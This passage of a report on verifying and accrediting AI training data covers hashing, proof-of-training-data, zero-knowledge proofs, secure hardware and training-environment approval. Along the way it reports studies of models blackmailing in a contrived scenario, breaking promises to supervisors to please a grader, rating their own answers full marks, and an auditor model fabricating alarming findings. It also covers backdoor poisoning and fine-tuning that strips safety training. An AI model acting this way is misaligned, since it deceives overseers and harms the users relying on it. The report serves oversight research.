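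A hash can verify only the contents of the files it was computed from. LAION-5B was a list of web links, so its hash could have verified the links but not the images behind them, which website owners could replace at any time. The accreditor should also hash the labels, the cleaning software and the instructions for weighting and ordering the examples, since all of these can affect the model. Even then, a matching hash shows only that the developer has the right files, and it may have trained the model on others. A written provenance record can state that the developer used the accredited files, but that is the developer's own unverified claim.

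### Checking a training run

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method called proof-of-training-data for checking which data produced a model. The developer gives an auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved at intervals during training. The auditor checks three things.

1. **The starting point and the order of the data.** Both must come from a random seed calculated from the dataset itself:

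   seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(d_a), r)

An auditor can test a developer's records of what a model was trained on. First, the developer has to set the order of the training examples with a seed, computed by hashing the examples together with a random number that the developer picks so that it can run several experiments. Changing one character in one example produces an unrelated seed and therefore an unrelated order, which makes it very hard to train on one dataset and later construct an innocent-looking one that would lead to the same model. Second, the auditor can look for signs of recent memorization, because a model does unusually well on examples that it has just trained on. The auditor subtracts the model's loss on an example from its average loss on held-out examples. If the records are accurate, the difference should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that example.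 Third, the auditor can repeat selected stretches of training by starting from one checkpoint, training on the declared data and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. Hardware noise prevents an exact match, so the auditor accepts a difference that is small relative to how far the parameters moved.

The first two checks use about 1.3 percent of the original training compute if the auditor tests 1 percent of the examples. Re-running any part of the training requires additional compute.

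Choi and colleagues tried the method mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, whose training they divided into 18 segments. They added undeclared data to one segment. The memorization check could not reveal this, because an auditor can't test examples that the developer never declared. But the parameters moved unusually far in that segment, and re-running it confirmed the discrepancy.

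If a developer hid the extra data without leaving any such sign, the auditor would have to choose segments at random. Re-running three of the 18 would take a sixth of the original training compute. Those three would have a one in six chance of including an altered segment if the developer had altered only one, and about a 90 percent chance if the developer had altered half.

The smallest addition in these experiments was 5 percent of one segment, or about 25 million tokens, whereas the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' models came to about 420,000 tokens. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect backdoors, copyright violations or small direct changes to the parameters. They offer it as a set of practical checks, not a proof. The method also requires an auditor who can keep the developer's secrets and has hardware that can repeat part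 of the training.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer convince an auditor that a model was trained on the accredited data without revealing the data or the model. The developer first publishes commitments to both, which work much like hashes. It then expresses every calculation in training as equations and produces a short proof that the equations hold for the committed values. The training procedure doesn't stay secret because, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, the proof or the program that checks it essentially contains the procedure.

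These proofs are slow because they must cover every adjustment of the parameters. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* describes a system that took 16.7 seconds to prove a calculation on handwritten digits that ran in 1.5 seconds. It says a faster system, zkDL, takes under a second per training step for a network with 10 million parameters, although *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives tens of seconds for a network of that size. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes per step for Kaizen, a 2024 system, on an image classifier. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about six months.

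Fine-tuning is easier to prove. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes proofs for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) ties such a proof to a committed dataset and reports proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step, so a 1,000-step job would take at most about nine hours to prove. An accreditor needs this kind of certificate, but the paper has long passages on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing, so its figures should be treated with caution until someone else reproduces them.

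Liang and colleagues prove a model's test results instead of its training. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test passages, and the developer proves how well that model did on them. Because the model is fixed first, the developer can't tune it to the test. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The method can't show which data the developer used, but for many behavior claims a test result tied to a particular model would be more useful than proof of its training data.

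### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware has much lower overhead, but it requires trusting the chip maker. It provides a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read or alter. When a program starts there, the hardware signs a measurement of the software so that someone elsewhere can confirm what is running, a process called attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on Blackwell chips the protected area covers the processor, the graphics chips and the links between them.

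That measurement covers the software loaded at launch, not data the program reads later. The training program would therefore have to hash the dataset while reading it and include the hash in a signed report. The accreditor would have to inspect the program to check that it did this and accepted no other data.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of secure hardware at under 7 percent for running an 8-billion-parameter model and near zero for one with 70 billion. The overhead may be higher for training, because many chips have to exchange data constantly. Older secure environments run on the main processor, where full-scale training is often impractical, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026). That paper proposes letting ordinary graphics chips do the heavy computation while the secure processor recalculates random parts of it. *PAL\*M* (2026) notes that newer graphics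 chips with their own protection could run the training. Researchers have found flaws in secure hardware, and it is harder to protect when the developer being checked keeps the machines in its own building.

| Method | What it can show | Largest model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' checks | Training did not depart greatly from the declared data | 1 billion parameters for the memorization check; 124 million for the main experiments | 1.3% of training compute, plus re-runs |
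| Zero-knowledge proof of full training | The developer followed the declared procedure on the committed data | Small image classifiers | Under a second to 15 minutes per step |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | The same, starting from a stated base model | 13 billion parameters | 17–31 seconds per step in one system |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test result | A particular model earned this score | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |
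| Secure hardware | A known program ran on genuine chips | 70 billion parameters, running a finished model | Near zero to 7% when running a model |

### What is the chat assistant's dataset?

The assistant's pretraining text is a fixed collection, so a developer could hash it and keep the records that Choi and colleagues ask for. The fine-tuning conversations are also a fixed file, but another model may have written many of the answers. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Engels and Nanda studied a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through only this kind of fine-tuning. The model tended to confuse dates and, in a contrived scenario, to resort to blackmail.

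Both habits came largely from the "teacher" model that had written the answers. Having a different teacher answer certain small sets of prompts removed the habits, but deleting those prompts did not. Perhaps the model still learned the habits from the remaining answers, but learned something else from the new teacher's answers. An accreditor who approved the dataset after filtering out bad examples would have been wrong to expect the habits to disappear.

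In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies tasks and a grader, which is the program or model that scores the answers. The model being trained writes the answers. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a 2-billion-parameter model answered 2,400 prompts 16 times each and rated its own answers from 0 to 9, and those ratings served as the rewards. An inspector could have read the 2,400 prompts in advance, but not the 38,400 answers and their ratings, which the model produced during training.

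Zhong ran this experiment 60 times, with two versions of the request for a rating. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet the resulting models differed. Some claimed to have feelings, one acted like a party loyalist, and another said its own answers deserved full marks. A certificate for the prompts would have been identical for all 60 models. However, this was a toy project, and developers would rarely let a model grade itself without any criteria.

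### How rewards change behavior

A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, helps explain why the tasks alone don't determine the result. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, training only makes some of the model's possible answers more likely and others less likely. Then

change in how common a trait is = covariance of w and s

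where w is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability, and s is 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose 20 percent of the assistant's answers flatter the user. The grader doesn't score flattery, but the flattering answers happen to be better written, so training multiplies their probability by 1.2 on average and the probability of other answers by 0.95. Flattery rises to 24 percent. With a different grader, the same tasks could give factors of 0.8 and 1.05, and flattery would fall to 16 percent. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* found this pattern in a small simulation, where traits became more common if they went along with high reward and rarer if they went along with low reward.

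Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. If such measurements become reliable, accreditors could look for pressures toward traits such as deception before a model becomes noticeably deceptive.

The model may also learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy was trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents that described the reverse. Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking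 a promise to a supervisor.

The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. More reinforcement learning had apparently made the model more responsive to what it had learned about the grader's rewards. An accreditor who tested such documents only on the early version would have badly underestimated their effect on the late one.

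The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such change. Still, Højmark and colleagues identify a serious difficulty for accreditation. A model whose goal is its grader's approval and a model that shares its developer's aims behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Inspecting the tasks can't reveal the difference, and neither can an ordinary test, since tests have graders too.

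### Could officials accredit the training environment?

Officials could try to accredit the whole environment: the tasks, the tools or simulated world the model uses to attempt them, and the grader. In one respect this would be easier than accrediting a dataset, because inspectors can run an environment before anyone trains on it. They could submit correct and incorrect answers and see how the grader scores them. If it rejected all of 300 randomly chosen wrong answers, inspectors could use the rule of three to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that it accepts no more than 1 percent of such answers.

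Training could quickly make that figure irrelevant, because it shifts the model's answers toward whatever earns a high score. Suppose 1 percent of the model's answers exploit a flaw in the grader, and each round of training raises the odds of such an answer by a fifth. After 25 rounds, about half the answers would exploit the flaw, and after 50, about 99 percent would.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) ran into this problem when they trained a model to investigate other models for hidden misbehavior. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and in another attempt for success on models with a planted fault. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established, though either reward rule might look sensible to an inspector. Comparing pairs of investigations worked better, but the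 researchers also had to include models without planted faults to keep false alarms low.

Inspectors would therefore have to base their approval partly on trial training, and keep reading the highest-scoring answers during the real training. They would also have to approve the mixture of environments. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to suggest that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, because trying to please the grader raises reward in every task, while other habits raise it only in some. If that is right, a hundred environments that each seemed harmless could together encourage a model to seek reward.

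Proving that the developer used the approved environment would also require new methods. Choi and colleagues' protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the data are unknown in advance. A developer could hash each batch of answers and scores as training produced them, which would make later tampering detectable but would only document the training after the fact.

### When should an accreditation lapse?

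Even a perfect training record covers only the model that the training produced, and a little more training can change that model's behavior. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, overcame the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on only ten deliberately harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Ordinary instruction datasets also weakened the safety of the models they tested, though less. Customers who fine-tune a model for their own task may therefore make it less safe without knowing it.

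The newer *Deep Ignorance* and insecure-code experiments support the same conclusion. The change can also be for the better. In Højmark and colleagues' study, both sets of documents made the early version of o3 break its promise much less often, perhaps because all the documents mentioned honesty.

Each Pentagon accreditation of a simulation covers one version and one use. If the same rule applied to training data, part of an approval would lapse whenever something relevant changed.

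| Change | What lapses | How to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| New or corrected data | Findings about the dataset as a whole | Inspect the changed items and recalculate proportions and coverage |
| A new base model | Claims about behavior, but not findings about the data | Repeat any trial training and test the new model |
| Later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Claims about the updated model's behavior | Inspect the added data or environments and test the updated model |
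| New conditions of use | The finding that the data suit the use, and any claim about performance there | Write a new intended use, compare the data with the new conditions and test in them |

Inspectors could renew an accreditation without repeating every check. If the vehicle classifier's developer added 15,000 photographs to an accredited 300,000, inspectors could identify the new ones from their hashes and sample only those to check the labels. They would still have to recount the vehicles of each type across the whole dataset, since the additions might all show trucks. Some deletions could also matter, since removing a few hundred photographs at a landowner's request might take out most of the school buses.

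Claims about the chat assistant's behavior would lapse often, because its developer may update it every few months and each business that fine-tunes it creates another version that the original approval doesn't cover. The developer could require those businesses to run a standard set of safety tests before using their versions, which would be cheaper than inspecting every customer's data.

Changed conditions are the easiest to overlook, because every file and hash can stay the same. A new model of delivery van might become common on the roads that the vehicle classifier monitors, or the enemy might start painting its armored vehicles differently. An expiry date would help by requiring someone to compare recent photographs with the training data at least once a year, even if nobody had reported a problem.
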